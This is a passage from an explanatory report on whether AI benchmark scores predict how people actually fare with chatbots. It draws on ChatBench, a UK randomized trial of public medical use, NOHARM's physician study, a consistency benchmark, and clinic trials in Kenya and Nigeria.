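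Testing the models without users also exaggerated the difference between them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points alone, but its users beat Llama's by only 9 points when they went straight to the chatbot and by 5 when they first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one might decide differently after seeing the smaller gaps.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark, with the user copying the question almost exactly and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which users gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in 36% of them. Although users had the complete question on the screen, they often asked the model a related one that left out something essential.

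Recruiting people is slow, so the researchers also built a simulated user. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations covering 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how well each method predicted real users' accuracy on individual questions.

| Method | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: average error | Llama: correlation | Llama: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 31 points | 0.21 | 40 points |
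| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Before fine-tuning, the simulated user seldom made the mistakes that people make. Fine-tuning helped, but most of the error remained, and for Llama the correlation was only slightly higher than that from testing the model alone with free text. The simulated user was also fine-tuned on conversations with the same two models, so this test doesn't show whether it can predict how people will do with a new model, which is what a developer would want.

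In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the answers of 667 participants and estimated that working with GPT-4o raised their scores by 24 points and working with Llama by 16, although Llama alone scored below the average participant. They also found that skill at working with a model is partly separate from skill at working alone. At least 38% of the variation in people's skill with a model was unrelated to their skill alone, and those who worked best with a model tended to be good at inferring what information the model had.

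In a pilot study of forecasting, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), cognitive ability predicted how accurate people were alone, but not who did well with AI. The same model could therefore help one group of users much more than another, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

### Members of the public and ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined themselves in one of ten scenarios, such as being a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and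 four others had listed the relevant conditions.

One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet. People in a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the best action | With a user: mentioned a relevant condition |
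|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the first message left out needed facts. Participants supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

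The researchers then checked whether an exam would have predicted these results, using 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how participants did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because each scenario had only about 24 exam questions and 60 responses per model, few enough that chance would obscure a real relationship. It also compares scenarios, so it suggests that exam scores don't predict which health problems users will struggle with. The trial included only three models, so it can't show whether a model with a higher exam score would help users more.

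Simulated patients were no better at predicting how real participants would do. They chose the best action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the rates for real participants. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did. The researchers had only given them instructions, whereas *ChatBench*'s better simulator was trained on data from real users.

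Chatbots helped people in *ChatBench* but not here, probably partly because the comparison groups differed. *ChatBench* compared people using a chatbot with people who had no help, while this study compared them with people using internet search. The tasks also differed. *ChatBench* participants had a complete question and four options, while participants here had to decide which symptoms to mention and name the conditions unprompted, as the man with tingling fingers would. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

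### How much of the gap could a better benchmark capture?

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from this trial to divide the fall from 95% to 34% into parts. They changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Relevant condition named | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description of the case | 95% | |
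| One message in the participant's own words | 83% | 12 points |
| Several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| Participant's final answer | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues argue that a better benchmark could capture the first two drops, which total 31 points, because both concern what goes into the conversation. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which only a study of people can measure. This breakdown comes from one trial, and the sizes of the first two drops depend on the order in which the changes are made, so Raman and colleagues treat it as an illustration.

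Current consultation benchmarks would capture less than the full 31 points. MIRAGE's main tasks score one reply to one message, so they could reflect at most the 12-point fall. NOHARM's questions come from doctors, who know what information a specialist needs. MedRealMM includes the earlier messages, but a human doctor asked the questions that prompted them, so it doesn't test whether the model could have obtained the same facts from the patient.

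*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes the related objection that medical benchmarks in general begin after somebody has put the problem into words. Doctors do much of that work by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

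### Doctors who leave out good advice

Doctors should find it easier than the public to describe a case and recognise good advice. Wu and colleagues tested this in NOHARM's randomized study of 101 generalist physicians, which used the benchmark's cases and scoring. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The study varied the order between physicians and compared each physician's plans across the three conditions.

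Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI. The gap was wider between physicians who used it and those who didn't, but that comparison is less reliable because the physicians who chose to use it may have differed in skill or had different cases.

Even with GPT-5.4's help, physicians scored below many models working alone. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per conversation, and sending more was not associated with a higher score. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended something appropriate that the physician then left out. Physicians also thought of useful actions that the model had missed. If they had added all the model's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did as they had used it.

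NOHARM's light penalty for harmless additions may explain part of that last result, but physicians also left out actions that specialists had rated as appropriate.

A simple model shows what this means for a benchmark that scores the model by itself. Let h be the share of necessary actions that a doctor would think of anyway, m the share of the remaining ones that the model suggests, and a the share of those suggestions that the doctor adopts. Then

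share of necessary actions in the final plan = h + (1 − h) × m × a.

Suppose a doctor working alone would include 50% of the necessary actions in a plan (all the numbers here are invented). Model A suggests 90% of the actions the doctor missed, but its list is so long that the doctor adopts only half of those suggestions, and the final plan covers 72.5% of the necessary actions. Model B suggests only 75% of the missed actions, but briefly enough that the doctor adopts 80% of those suggestions, and the final plan covers 80%. A consultation benchmark would rank Model A first because it measures something close to the share of missed actions a model suggests. A multiple-choice exam doesn't measure how many suggestions the doctor adopts either, and it measures the model's ability to suggest missed actions less directly, because the answer options supply the suggestions.

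### Right once or right every time?

People's results also depend on whether a model gives the same good answer each time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. Each model answered every version six times. If it got c of the six right, the chance that four tries picked at random were all correct is

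C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives 1 for six correct answers and 1/3 for five. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the chance of getting 16 tries right in a row, so a single slip in 24 attempts cuts a family's score by two-thirds.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. If failures had been independent and equally likely on every try, the average would have been about 60%. It was higher because the models tended to fail repeatedly on particular versions and get the others right every time. Small gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the stricter measure.

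These figures don't estimate how reliable medical or farming advice is. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. People answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly on one try, below the best models' scores.

Single-try accuracy is the right figure for a patient who asks once. The stricter measure matters more to a clinic that wants everyone with the same complaint to get the same sound advice. An average score can hide differences in the advice people get. In the British trial, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

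Either kind of benchmark can measure consistency by repeating and rewording its questions, as NOHARM does with its variants. Doing this takes less work with multiple choice, because nobody has to grade 16 full replies.

### Do patients, farmers or clients end up better off?

The best evidence on patients comes from Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI tool. Clinical officers treat patients without a doctor present. According to Michigan Public (2026), the tool used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes. The University of Birmingham, which led the study, calls it one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves results for patients.

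Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, though a useful one remains possible.

Expert reviewers who read the written records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI help. They also rated about 92% of 1,000 urgent warnings from the tool as safe and appropriate. Much of this good advice again went unused, since officers fully followed only 20% of the warnings and ignored 23%.

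*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of health workers in Nigeria. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans health workers made with AI, but physicians at the clinics found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment, and laboratory tests showed mixed effects. Health workers followed the model's good recommendations only slightly more often than its other recommendations.

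In both countries, experts favoured the AI-assisted plans, but more direct measures showed no clear gain. This should worry designers of consultation benchmarks, because a rubric score is also an expert judgement of written text. The Kenyan result may have a less worrying explanation, since about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure and even much better plans could have improved that figure only slightly.

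Each trial tested a single tool, so neither shows whether a tool with a better benchmark score would have helped more. OpenAI's later models score higher on HealthBench, but that doesn't show whether patients in the Kenyan clinics would have done better with one of them.

The evidence for farming is thinner. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) reports that, in a computer simulation, AI advice raised maize yields by 15% in an irrigated region and 22% in a rain-fed one. Trials with farmers are still only planned. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), most of 36 surveyed farmers in Ghana estimated that AI advice checked by extension officers had saved most of their crop, but the study did not measure yields. No study found for this report links either kind of benchmark score to measured harvests or to the outcomes of legal clients' cases.

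### Which kind of score predicts use better?

There is no direct evidence that consultation benchmarks predict results with real users better than multiple-choice benchmarks do. A test would need several models, each with both kinds of score and results from real users. *ChatBench* tested only two models and the British trial only three. A benchmark that ranked three models at random would get the order right one time in six.

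The indirect evidence modestly favors consultation benchmarks. Testing the model on participants' own words brought its measured accuracy 12 points closer to the accuracy participants achieved, and only a benchmark with real messages can include that effect. In *ChatBench*, free-text answers also predicted users' accuracy better than single-letter answers did, but the questions came from an exam and the model still saw the options. That result supports having models answer multiple-choice questions in free text as much as it supports replacing those questions.

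Paying participants for a direct test would be cheap. Bean, Payne and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for up to two responses. At that rate, 600 responses for each of ten models would cost £6,750, far less than the roughly $230,000 that ClinConsensus cost to build, though staff, software and scoring would cost extra. The number of models would limit the study more than participants' pay. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.70 between benchmark scores and users' results would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Such a study could show whether a benchmark predicts users' results at all, but it would probably need many more models to show which of the two kinds of benchmark predicts them better.
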